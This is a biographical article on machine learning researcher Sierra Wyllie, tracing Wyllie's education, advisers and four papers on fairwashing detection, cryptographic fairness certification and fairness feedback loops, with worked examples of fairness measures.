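# Sierra Wyllie: education, research and current role in machine learning

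## Education, research posts and field of work

Sierra Wyllie is a graduate student at the University of Toronto who researches trustworthy machine learning, a field that tries to make models secure, private, fair and reliable. Wyllie has done most of this work in the CleverHans Lab, which Nicolas Papernot leads at the university and at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Wyllie joined the lab in May 2021, early in an undergraduate engineering degree, and published four papers with it between 2022 and 2025.

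The latest evidence of Wyllie's position is from October 2026, when Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, listed Wyllie among the PhD students on his homepage, with Toronto as the university and Papernot as co-adviser. Papernot's homepage named the same two advisers in April 2026 but described Wyllie as an MSc student who started in fall 2025. Wyllie's profile page on the CleverHans Lab site also said "MSc student" that month. Wyllie may have moved from the master's to a doctorate after April, but Hardt's list has no heading for master's students, so he may put everyone he advises under the PhD heading. Either way, Wyllie was a graduate student of both men in October 2026, and the MSc is the only graduate programme with a known start date.

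Papernot's entry for Wyllie also mentions a DeepMind scholarship and the "Sergiy and Tetyana Kryvoruchku Scholarship". According to MacFarlane's *DeepMind establishes four new graduate scholarships at U of T*, a gift from the British AI company established the DeepMind scholarships for 2020–21, for three master's students and one doctoral student in the Department of Computer Science. The other scholarship is probably one of the eleven in the Faculty of Arts & Science described in the University of Toronto's *A never-ending gift*, which spells the name Kryvoruchko.

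### Early research in Kentucky, 2018–2020

Wyllie began doing research before university, in network security. According to Wyllie's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2022), Wyllie attended the Gatton Academy, a residential school for mathematics and science on the campus of Western Kentucky University, from 2018 to 2020 and did research in the university's computer science department. The main project was to detect intrusions into drone networks. According to Wyllie's personal website, written in the third undergraduate year, Wyllie built a classifier in Python with scikit-learn and trained it on CICIDS-2017, a public collection of network traffic that mixes ordinary connections with staged attacks. Such a classifier takes a numerical summary of each connection, including its duration and packet sizes, and returns a label.

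The titles of the talks and posters show that the project grew from binary detection in 2019, in which the model only separates attacks from normal traffic, to multiclass detection by 2020, in which it also identifies the type of attack. The binary version won first place among the undergraduate posters at a regional conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. Grants of $3,000 from the university and $1,500 from the academy paid for the summer of 2019. CICIDS-2017 comes from a testbed of ordinary computers, so good results on it would not show how well the classifier works on a drone's own traffic.

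Wyllie also surveyed metaheuristics for load balancing, which means spreading work across servers so that none is overloaded. Metaheuristics are general-purpose search procedures, such as genetic algorithms, that look for a good allocation when finding the best one would take too long.

Wyllie's first publication, *The impact of DDoS attacks on application containers, system containers, and virtual machines*, written with A. White, P. O'Boyle and M. Galloway, appeared in 2020 in the proceedings of the 17th International Conference on Information Technology–New Generations. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its real users. The paper is about how these attacks affect three ways of dividing one physical computer among several jobs. An application container packages a single program with the files it needs.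 A system container behaves like a whole operating system but shares the host's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, while a virtual machine runs its own kernel. Wyllie's later papers are on other subjects, though the 2025 paper is also about security.

Between school and university, from June to August 2020, Wyllie was an engineering intern at Space Tango, a Kentucky company that runs experiments in orbit. Wyllie says the job included assembling electrical components that later went to the International Space Station and working on user interfaces, tracking the direction of fluids, and phase microscopy, a technique for imaging transparent samples.

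### Toronto, the CleverHans Lab and the OECD

Wyllie entered Engineering Science at the University of Toronto in 2020 and specialised in machine learning. In May 2021, at the end of first year, Wyllie joined Papernot's lab as a research intern. A grant of 6,000 Canadian dollars from the Engineering Science programme funded research on fairness in machine learning until August, and the internship continued after that. The CV lists Papernot and Ali Shahin Shamsabadi as research mentors. Shamsabadi, then at the Alan Turing Institute in London and a visitor at the lab, is the first author of the group's 2022 and 2023 papers with Wyllie.

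In the summer of 2022, Wyllie worked remotely as a technical intern for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The internship ran from May to September according to Wyllie's CV, but from June to August according to Wyllie's website. Wyllie was attached to the OECD's expert group on AI compute and climate, where "compute" means the processors, data centres and related infrastructure used to run AI systems. According to the OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment*, the group contributes to a basic framework for governments to measure their domestic computing capacity. Wyllie describes the internship as developing ways to explain why compute matters for national development.

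The OECD produced two reports in consultation with this group. *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) received committee approval on 28 September 2022, so its drafting probably overlapped with the internship. *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a guide for governments that, according to its abstract, lacked "data on, or a targeted plan for" their national AI compute. Wyllie's CV and website mention neither report, so any claim that Wyllie contributed to them would be a guess.

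The CV and the website both give 2025 as the year of the bachelor's degree, but they date from well before then, so they give only the planned date. The start of the MSc in fall 2025 is better, though indirect, evidence that the degree was awarded, since a master's programme normally requires a completed first degree.

Wyllie's stated interests have changed little. The website, from the 2022–23 academic year, describes them as "fairness and security for trustworthy ML". An old CleverHans Lab member list, also from the undergraduate years, gives "Fairness, Reliability, Safety". The absence of "security" there is weak evidence of a change, given the subject of the 2025 paper.

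### The two advisers

The Vector Institute (2025) describes itself as an independent, not-for-profit corporation for the advancement of AI. The governments of Ontario and Canada fund it, along with industry sponsors. Papernot is a faculty member of the institute and also, according to the CleverHans Lab's *Prof. Nicolas Papernot*, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, computer science and law at the University of Toronto. He co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and helped found the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, where Wyllie's 2025 paper appeared.

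Papernot's research combines computer security, privacy and machine learning. In *Nicolas Papernot*, a short statement for the Steacie Prize, a Canadian science award, Papernot (2025) highlights two early results. One was that an attacker can find inputs that make a model fail systematically without knowing anything about the model's internals. The other was that models can leak their training data, especially when several parties train a model together and the intermediate updates become visible.

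The group's more recent projects, as the  lists them, are broader.

They include private learning, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen records from a model after training. Proof-of-learning lets a model's owner show that they trained it. The Vector Institute also lists the cryptographic auditing of models and the collapse of generative models, the two projects closest to Wyllie's 2023 and 2024 papers.

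Hardt approaches similar questions from a social perspective. He was an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, before the Max Planck Society appointed him. He started part-time in July 2021 and was due to be in Tübingen full-time from January 2022 (*Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, a notice from the German science news service idw). His department there, Social Foundations of Computation, studies how the use of machine learning distributes resources and opportunity (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Scientific foundations for machine learning in the social world*). The Simons Foundation's *Moritz Hardt, Ph.D* highlights his work on fairness, privacy, scientific validity and strategic behaviour. He co-founded the Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning and co-wrote the textbook *Fairness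 and Machine Learning*.

Hardt's research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the thing they predict, is closely related to Wyllie's 2024 paper. For example, a platform's model influences what people consume and so alters the data from which the next model will learn. Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner surveyed the area in a 2025 article listed in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Publications*. Wyllie has no paper among the department's newest entries, up to April 2026, or among the four 2026 papers in Papernot's selection from that month, so it is unclear what Wyllie and Hardt are working on together.

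### The four papers and two measures of fairness

Wyllie's papers with Papernot's group are *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), on detecting misleading explanations of unfair models; *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023), on cryptographic proof of fair training; *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), on bias from training on the output of earlier models; and *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), on tampering by a hired trainer. The index dblp lists the last paper under the name Sierra Calanda Wyllie. The lab's page gives its title with "Duplicated" instead of dblp's "Replicated".

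Checking whether a model treats two groups fairly requires choosing a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures can disagree. For example, a bank might use a model to decide on loans. Here A is an applicant's group, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not, and Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

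P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds holds when the groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

When y = 1, the formula compares people who would repay, and when y = 0, it compares people who would default. Here is an invented set of decisions on 200 applicants.

| Group | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them | All approvals |
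|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (100 people) | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| b (100 people) | 30 | 24 | 70 | 14 | 38 |

The true-positive rate is 48/60 = 80% in group a and 24/30 = 80% in group b. The false-positive rate is 8/40 = 20% in group a and 14/70 = 20% in group b. So the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity, because it approves 56% of group a and only 38% of group b.

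Suppose the bank now closes that gap by approving 18 more people in group b: the 6 remaining applicants who would repay and 12 who would default. Both groups then have an approval rate of 56%, but group b's true-positive rate rises to 30/30 = 100% and its false-positive rate to 26/70, or about 37%, so equalized odds no longer holds.

A better model would not remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group that would repay, the group's approval rate is

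TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Under equalized odds these two rates are the same in both groups, and the approval rates then differ by (TPR − FPR) × (pₐ − p_b). In the table that is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the gap of 18 points. It vanishes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if TPR equals FPR, and a model with equal TPR and FPR approves good and bad risks alike. Even a perfect model, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, would leave a gap of 30 points here.

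The choice between the two measures depends partly on how far one trusts the record of who repays. Equalized odds takes that record as given. If group b defaults more often because past lenders charged it higher interest, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still pass the old disadvantage on. Demographic parity avoids that problem because it ignores repayment, but a bank could therefore satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. An auditor can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, whereas checking equalized odds requires repayment outcomes, which a bank never learns for the people it refused.

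Exact equality is rare in real data, so researchers usually report a gap and set a tolerance for it. The original decisions have a demographic parity gap of 0.18 and an equalized odds gap of 0. After the 18 extra approvals, the demographic parity gap is 0 and the equalized odds gap is 0.20. The equalized odds gap here follows the common convention of taking the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

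(Label correction: the marker written "S Vector" in "The two advisers" should be S8.)

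## Checking whether a model is fair: the papers of 2022 and 2023

Wyllie's first two papers with Papernot's group are about how an outsider can check whether a model treats groups fairly when its owner wants to keep it secret. Ali Shahin Shamsabadi led both, and Wyllie was fourth of eight authors on the 2022 paper and second of eight on the 2023 paper. The 2022 paper describes a test that an auditor can run without the owner's help. The 2023 paper uses cryptography to let an owner prove that its model is fair.

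### Catching a misleading explanation

Lenders and insurers use models, such as deep neural networks, that are too complex for a person to follow. When customers or regulators demand reasons, a company can offer a surrogate model, a simple and readable model, such as a small decision tree, trained to reproduce the complex model's decisions. The company can then explain its decisions without revealing the original, which it may regard as a trade secret. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the original.

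Surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can differ from the original model on different people, so some look much fairer than others. A dishonest company can present one that looks fairer than the model it uses. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice and left its detection to future work. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a misleading surrogate also works for people outside the group it was meant to satisfy, and can carry over to other models. They expected detection to be difficult.

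Ulrich Aïvodji and Sébastien Gambs also co-wrote the first paper with Wyllie, *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The paper considers a group of users who suspect discrimination and give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor requires the company to supply a surrogate model, runs the same cases through it and compares its answers with those decisions. The measure of fairness is demographic parity, partly because the auditor cannot know which decisions were correct.

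Suppose a model accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B, while the surrogate accepts 50% and 45%. The surrogate shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 5. To do this, it must turn acceptances into rejections for at least 10% of group A, and rejections into acceptances for at least 15% of group B. If the groups are equally large, fidelity can still be as high as 87.5%, so high overall fidelity does not rule out fairwashing.

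A real surrogate would also make some errors in the other direction. The table compares a fairwashed surrogate of that kind with an honest one, both with a fidelity of 82.5%.

| Surrogate | Group | Accepts, among people the model accepts (T) | Accepts, among people the model rejects (F) | Accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 82.5% | 17.5% | 56.5% |
| Honest | B | 82.5% | 17.5% | 37% |
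| Fairwashed | A | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Fairwashed | B | 90% | 26% | 45% |

Even the honest surrogate shows a gap of only 19.5 points, although the model's gap is 30. This is the paper's main theoretical point. If p_A is the share of group A that the model accepts, the amount by which a surrogate understates the gap is

model's gap × (1 + F_B − T_B) − (T_A − T_B) × p_A − (F_A − F_B) × (1 − p_A)

The last two terms are zero when the surrogate imitates the model equally well in both groups. The first term remains and grows with the model's unfairness. An auditor therefore cannot assume that every understatement of unfairness is deliberate, because ordinary imitation errors make an unfair model look somewhat fairer.

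Shamsabadi and colleagues state the theorem more strongly, saying that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated if the model violates demographic parity. Their proof sketch supports this for a surrogate with equal error rates in the two groups. A surrogate that imitated the model perfectly would have no first term, and unequal errors could cancel that term by chance. Neither is likely in practice, so the result is best read as a warning about typical surrogates.

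The detector, FRAUD-Detect (short for "FaiRness AUDit Detection"), looks for the part of the understatement that comes from unequal imitation. For each group it calculates T and F and their complements, 1 − T and 1 − F. It then compares the two sets of rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

divergence = sum over the four rates of (rate in A) × log(rate in A / rate in B)

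The honest surrogate in the table has a divergence of 0, and the fairwashed one about 0.20, using natural logarithms. The auditor sets a threshold and treats any surrogate with a divergence above it as fairwashed.

The experiments used three public datasets: COMPAS (criminal defendants), Adult Income (US census data) and Bank Marketing (a bank's sales calls). The team trained four kinds of complex model and explained them with simpler surrogates, which were decision trees and logistic regression (which adds up weighted features). As the surrogates' parity gaps fell, the divergence rose. In one COMPAS case, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence.

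A company that knows about the detector could look for a surrogate that stays under the threshold. To measure this risk, the team calculated the range of parity gaps among high-fidelity surrogates with limited divergence. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate with no gap at all. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half of the unfairness. According to the paper's introduction, a company evading detection can achieve only gaps above 10%, but this evidently holds only for strict thresholds. A strict threshold also catches more honest surrogates. The right threshold depends on the data and the model too, because the divergence responds differently in each case.

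The test is narrower than a fairness audit. A surrogate that hasn't been manipulated should pass even if the model discriminates, so a pass is no evidence that the model is fair. The auditor can measure the model's own fairness gap among complainants directly from the decisions they hand over, and FRAUD-Detect adds evidence of whether the company manipulated its explanation. People who complain are also unlikely to be a random sample of customers, so the audit may miss unfairness among the rest.

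A later revision of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) contains a proof that an auditor cannot detect fairwashing without some external reference. It proposes using a second, trusted source of data, even an imperfect one. In FRAUD-Detect, users' records of the decisions they actually received can serve as this source. If the company supplied those records instead, it could falsify them as well.

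### Proving that training was fair

The result of auditing a finished model can depend heavily on which cases the auditor tests, and the audit may expose the model or its training data. For these reasons, *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) moved the fairness check to the training itself. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, gave the paper an oral presentation in a category labelled "top 5%".

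The method is for decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. At each point, a standard learning algorithm picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome, a reduction called information gain. *Confidential-PROFITT* also calculates how much each question reveals about the sensitive attribute, and limits that amount.

In an invented example, a bank has 100 loan applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, half of whom would repay. It accepts everyone on the "yes" side of a question. If the question is about postcode, that side has 40 people from group A and 10 from group B, and 38 of those 50 would repay. If it is about income, that side has 28 from group A and 22 from group B, and 36 would repay.

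| Question | Information about repayment | Information about group | Correct decisions | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.20 bits | 0.28 bits | 76% | 80% | 20% |
| Income | 0.14 bits | 0.01 bits | 72% | 56% | 44% |

The standard algorithm would choose postcode. With a limit of 0.05 bits on information about the group, the algorithm has to choose income. The parity gap then falls from 60 points to 12, and accuracy falls by 4 points. On real data, the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the useful features are related to the group.

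Small amounts of information can add up, so a limit on each question does not set the same limit on the final gap. Ten levels of questions at 0.01 bits each could reveal up to 0.1 bits about group membership, as much as a rule that accepts 68% of one group and 32% of another equally large group. The limit's effect on the fairness of the whole tree therefore has to be tested. In experiments by Shamsabadi and colleagues, limiting the information made the final tree less unfair.

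The cryptographic part lets an auditor confirm that the company followed such a procedure. It has three main steps:

1. The company commits to its training data and its tree. A commitment is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope: the auditor cannot read the contents, and the company cannot change them later without the auditor noticing.
2. The two sides agree on a public calculation that tests whether the tree meets the fairness limits on the data.
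3. The company gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed data and tree pass the test. An honest company can always convince the auditor, and a company whose tree fails has almost no chance of doing so. The auditor learns nothing else about the tree or the people in the data.

The team tried the method on COMPAS, Adult, Default Credit (credit card records), and Communities and Crime (census and crime figures for US communities). A company could certify a tree for either demographic parity or equalized odds in less than two minutes. The method also extends to ensembles, which combine the decisions of many trees.

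The certificate takes two minutes, which is little time for something a company needs only once per model. But it covers only the committed tree, so the company could still certify one model and use another. As Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) point out in *OATH*, the company has to add a further proof for each decision to show that a customer's decision came from the committed tree.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* (2024) lets anyone check the proof, without a live exchange between the company and a particular auditor. *ZKBoost* (2026), which cites *Confidential-PROFITT*, describes the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

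### False data, new populations and other measures

The mathematics guarantees that a tree meets the fairness limits on the data the company committed to, but not that those data are real or representative. Franzese and colleagues explain that a dishonest company could construct an "easy" dataset on which its model looks fair even though it treats real customers unfairly. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them led the 2023 paper. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) had already reported that the researchers were working on certification for data collection and deployment, the stages before and after training.

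In July 2026, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, including Papernot, studied companies that know the audit data in advance and choose their training data accordingly (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). The training is honest, so a proof of training reveals nothing wrong. In experiments on three datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the resulting models had a parity gap close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1 on new data from the same population. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data regularly failed to flag a problem.

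Luck and colleagues reviewed nine earlier certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged data. They list *Confidential-PROFITT* as not resilient. Their fairness experiments attacked a generic audit with a known test set, so the results do not measure how much a company could manipulate *Confidential-PROFITT* itself. That method is vulnerable because the company supplies the data on which the whole certificate depends. Luck and colleagues also stress that the cryptography in the earlier methods is technically sound.

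To fix this, they have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh test set, so the company cannot prepare for it. The company then proves in zero knowledge how the model performs on that set. This gives a guarantee about the wider population, with a margin that depends on the sample size. In their version for accuracy, 10,000 test cases and a margin of 2 percentage points keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 0.1%. For instance, if the target error rate is 5%, the model passes with a measured rate of up to 7%, and the auditor can be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. The same approach works for demographic parity.

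Fresh data are often hard to get, and reusing a test set gives the next company a chance to prepare. *AudiFair* (2026) uses a cryptographic version of a coin toss to generate test data that neither the auditor nor the company can manipulate. The audit takes place entirely before deployment and needs no data from real users. This is convenient for a regulator deciding whether to allow a model, but the audit doesn't cover what happens after the model is deployed.

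A model that is fair to one population can be unfair to another. For example, a bank may certify a model as fair using data on its existing customers, then expand into a region where income and group membership are related differently. The certificate would still be mathematically valid, but it would provide little evidence about the model's fairness to the new customers. The published version of *OATH*, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025), addresses this problem by basing certificates on the data a company receives while its model is in use.

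In *OATH*, a customer gets an ordinary answer and a cryptographic record that prevents the company from altering the query later. The auditor then checks a sample of the recorded answers, and the number of checks hardly grows with the number of customers. In the 2024 version, answering a customer took 0.23 seconds. The later audit averaged 9.7 seconds per query for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. *OATH* also works with any type of model that produces a score, whereas *Confidential-PROFITT* requires trees and a particular training algorithm. However, the *OATH* audit finds unfairness only after people have received the decisions.

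Fresh data and continued checks do not determine which measure of fairness to certify. A model can satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, so a bank could honestly certify it under the first measure without mentioning the second. Both measures compare whole groups. *FairProof* (2024) instead certifies that a neural network is individually fair, meaning that it treats similar people similarly. Franzese and colleagues report that this proof took about four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters. Someone still has to decide what counts as "similar", which sensitive attribute to examine and how large a gap to tolerate, and a company that decides these itself can choose criteria its model already meets.

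## Bias from training on synthetic data: the paper of 2024

Even if a model is proven fair today, later models trained on its outputs may not be. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), Wyllie's third paper with Papernot's group, simulates this kind of training with chains of up to 40 models, each learning from the one before. In these simulations, accuracy, fairness and the representation of smaller groups usually declined. Wyllie was first author of the paper, which appeared in June 2024 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

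Ilia Shumailov, the second author, has a doctorate in computer science from Cambridge. Shumailov joined Papernot's group as a postdoctoral researcher in 2021 and was at Oxford when the paper appeared. By October 2025 Shumailov had left a research post at Google DeepMind to run a company that builds security tools for AI, according to the speaker's biography for the Cambridge talk *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (2025).

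Shumailov and Papernot had already co-written *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), which introduced the term "model collapse". Wyllie is not among its six authors. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when generative models, which produce text or images, train repeatedly on generated data. One cause is that a finite sample can miss rare features. If 1% of images show some feature, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on such a sample cannot reproduce the feature. The other cause is that a model may be too simple to fit its data exactly. The next model inherits both kinds of error and adds its own. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually all outputs resemble some average of the original data.

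### One name for several feedback loops

Synthetic data are training data that a model has produced or labelled. Wyllie and colleagues coined the term "model-induced distribution shift" (MIDS) for any change that earlier models' outputs cause in the available training data. Examples include model collapse and performative prediction, which Hardt studies. When predictions change outcomes in a way that entrenches discrimination, researchers call this an unfairness feedback loop.

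The paper's historical example is a set of maps from the 1930s that graded American neighbourhoods by lending risk and marked down those where Black and Jewish people lived. Banks probably used the maps to refuse loans. This limited Black home ownership and deepened segregation, which shaped the records later lenders relied on. Wyllie and colleagues treat such a map as an early classification model.

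These feedback loops also include disparity amplification, in which a model works badly for a group, members of the group stop using it, and the next dataset contains fewer of them. A single name for the loops is useful because they can occur together. For instance, a classifier may label images produced by a generator, so that the next model inherits the errors of both.

The change from one model to the next can be small. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of a dataset and each model's output contains only nine-tenths of the minority share in its training data. The minority's share is 27% in the first model's output and 24.3% in the second's. After five generations it is 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or 17.7%. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would not see a drop of more than 3 points.

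### Chains of classifiers and chains of generators

Wyllie and colleagues first trained three models on an original dataset. A generator, G₀, produces new images, one classifier labels them, and another identifies the sensitive group. Together these models stand in for an endless supply of original data and human annotators.

In a chain of classifiers, the images always come from G₀ and only the source of the labels changes. The original labelling model labels the images for the first classifier, C₀. Then C₀ labels the images for C₁, C₁ labels them for C₂, and so on:

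Cᵢ = train(images from G₀, labels from Cᵢ₋₁)

In a chain of generators, the images change as well. Each generator learns from its predecessor's images, and each generation also has a classifier:

Gᵢ = train(images from Gᵢ₋₁)

Cᵢ = train(images from Gᵢ, labels from Cᵢ₋₁)

The team also ran a version in which the original labelling model labelled every generation, to separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. For disparity amplification, they used real data for half the training set but selected it to match the previous classifier's predictions. If that classifier rarely gave a group the favourable label, the real data contained few favourably labelled examples from that group.

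| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Whether a handwritten digit is below 5 | Red or green digits | 40 |
| ColoredSVHN | The same, for photographed house numbers | Red or green digits | 40 |
| CelebA | Whether annotators called a celebrity's face attractive | Gender | 5–10 |
| FairFace | Gender | Race (seven categories) and age (two) | 5–10 |

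The team added colour to the digit datasets, giving one colour to 70% of the images with the favourable label and a second colour to 70% of the others. This creates an association between group and label that a model can exaggerate.

### What changed over the generations

In the chains of classifiers, accuracy on the two datasets of digits fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. The fairness gaps for demographic parity and equalized odds both widened, each by about 0.2 on ColoredSVHN. The images came from the same generator throughout, so the labels alone caused these changes, as Wyllie and colleagues stated in the preprint of March 2024.

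The results on faces are harder to attribute to feedback. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations and the equalized odds gap grew by 0.2. But the original labelling model, trained on real photographs, was 88% accurate, so most of the drop in accuracy came before the loop started, when the first classifier was trained on G₀'s poor images. On CelebA, the classifiers were close to chance from the beginning, also because G₀ misrepresented the data.

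Chains of generators did worse. Their data became useless for training a classifier at generation 15 on ColoredMNIST, at generation 5 on ColoredSVHN, and somewhere between generations 1 and 5 on the two face datasets. The handwritten digits all came to resemble an 8, and the house numbers a 3. On CelebA, accuracy dropped by 15% and the "minoritized" group vanished from the generated images.

The minoritized group in the CelebA experiment was men, who made up 42% of the training images. The team calls its choice of favoured groups and labels arbitrary. For the digits, the team defined the "beneficial" class as the one collapse moved towards. The experiments therefore show that collapse can erase a group, but they give no reason to expect that group to be one that already suffers discrimination. Wyllie and colleagues found it hard to predict which category would take over. On FairFace, the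 images deteriorated badly, but the balance of classes and groups held.

The abstract also mentions harm in "initially unbiased datasets". The best evidence for this is FairFace, which contains roughly equal numbers of faces from each racial category. The model that identified race was still right about 80% of the time for white faces and about 45% for the others. ColoredMNIST also has equal groups and equal classes, but the team built in a link between group and class. In a separate test without that link, changing the relative size of the groups made little difference.

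A developer could miss most of this, because accuracy looked close to 100% and unfairness close to zero when the team scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels. On ColoredMNIST, the equalized odds gap measured this way averaged less than 0.06 in every generation, while the gap on the original test data grew to more than 0.2. A fairness certificate that relied on the predecessor's labels would be just as misleading.

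As the generated digits drifted, classifiers that learned from their predecessors adapted to the new images and ended up 10–20 percentage points more accurate than classifiers that kept the original labelling model. They were also much less fair, by as much as 0.6 on ColoredMNIST, because they increasingly gave the favourable label only to the favoured group. Classifiers that kept the original model eventually gave everyone the favourable label, so their small gap between groups is misleading because they no longer distinguished anyone.

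### Algorithmic reparation

If models inevitably alter the data that later models learn from, people could also alter that data on purpose. In 2021, Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed algorithmic reparation, the use of algorithms to redress past discrimination against a group. It draws on intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages compound for people who belong to several marginalised groups. In predictive policing, for example, it could mean giving less weight to the records of people the police have watched too closely, requiring stronger evidence before the model flags them, or abolishing the system.

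Wyllie and colleagues simulated one narrow form of this with an algorithm called STAR. Models learn from small batches of examples, and STAR is designed to fill each batch equally from every combination of group and label. It draws more examples than the batch needs, usually 25% more, fills as many of the quotas as it can, and fills the rest of the batch at random.

Suppose a batch has 100 places and the data have the same mix as ColoredMNIST: two large categories of 35% each and two small ones of 15% each. STAR draws 125 examples, about 19 from each small category and 43 or 44 from each large one. Each category's quota is 25, so STAR takes all the examples from the small categories and 25 from each large one. That fills 88 places, and the other 12 can only go to the large categories. The small categories each rise from 15% of the batch to 19%, well short of 25%. Any greater change has to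 build up over the generations, as each model passes slightly more balanced data to the next.

In the chains of classifiers, STAR reduced both fairness gaps on ColoredMNIST, ColoredSVHN and CelebA. On ColoredMNIST the equalized odds gap began to rise again after generation 15, while the demographic parity gap kept falling. The two measures conflict here because equalized odds is calculated as if the original labels were correct, and STAR is designed to move away from those labels. On FairFace, STAR did not make the classifiers fairer, because G₀ produced too few usable faces from most racial categories for the algorithm to select.

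In the chains of generators, balancing the generators' batches preserved groups and labels better than balancing the classifiers' batches. On ColoredMNIST and CelebA it also produced fairer but less accurate classifiers, while on ColoredSVHN it widened both fairness gaps. Once half the data were real and subject to disparity amplification, balancing the classifiers' batches worked much better. STAR also has a drawback for the people it is meant to help, because it repeatedly selects examples from small categories, which exposes them to more mislabelling and may speed up collapse in that part of the data.

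STAR also requires group labels. The model used to identify groups was perfectly accurate for coloured digits but only 62% accurate for race in FairFace. Many organisations don't collect these labels, and a model that predicts them may add errors.

Wyllie and colleagues base their method on the view that machine learning systems are not neutral, and that believing they are allows unfair loops to continue. On this view, a developer who trains on whatever data exist has still chosen to accept past decisions as the standard. The experiments support the factual claim that models change the data by which people judge later models, but they cannot show what anyone is owed. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They had no real case to study, chose equal quotas for convenience and do not claim to have achieved equity or justice. They assign responsibility for MIDS mainly to the people who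 own models, publish or collect data, and use the systems.

### How much real data stays in the mix

The most severe results come from chains in which each model learns only from its immediate predecessor, with no real data after the start, which Wyllie and colleagues call a worst case. When they mixed real and synthetic data equally, the decline slowed greatly. On ColoredMNIST, where they varied the mix, performance and fairness generally worsened as the share of synthetic data grew.

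Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already analysed a milder situation, in which people go on labelling new examples and nobody discards the old ones. Let m be the number of new human-labelled examples in each round and k the number of model-labelled ones. If a model's outputs never differ from its training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, then the total drift from the original human data is at most

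δ × (m + k) / m

Bias can grow to at most twice δ when there are equal numbers of human and model labels, no matter how many rounds follow. The limit rises to ten times δ when there are nine model labels for every human one. The theorem sets no limit when there are no new human labels, so the decline in Wyllie's fully synthetic chains does not contradict it.

The size of δ depends on how a model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label calls every new picture a nurse. If there are as many new pictures as old ones, nurses rise from 67% of the labels to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at 67%, though it makes more mistakes about individuals. In their experiments,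 language models that sampled their words drifted much less towards toxic text than models that searched for the most likely sentence, which fits this account.

Stability in this sense is weaker than fairness, because a model that accurately reproduces discriminatory records has a δ of zero. Wyllie and colleagues add to the earlier work by also measuring differences between groups.

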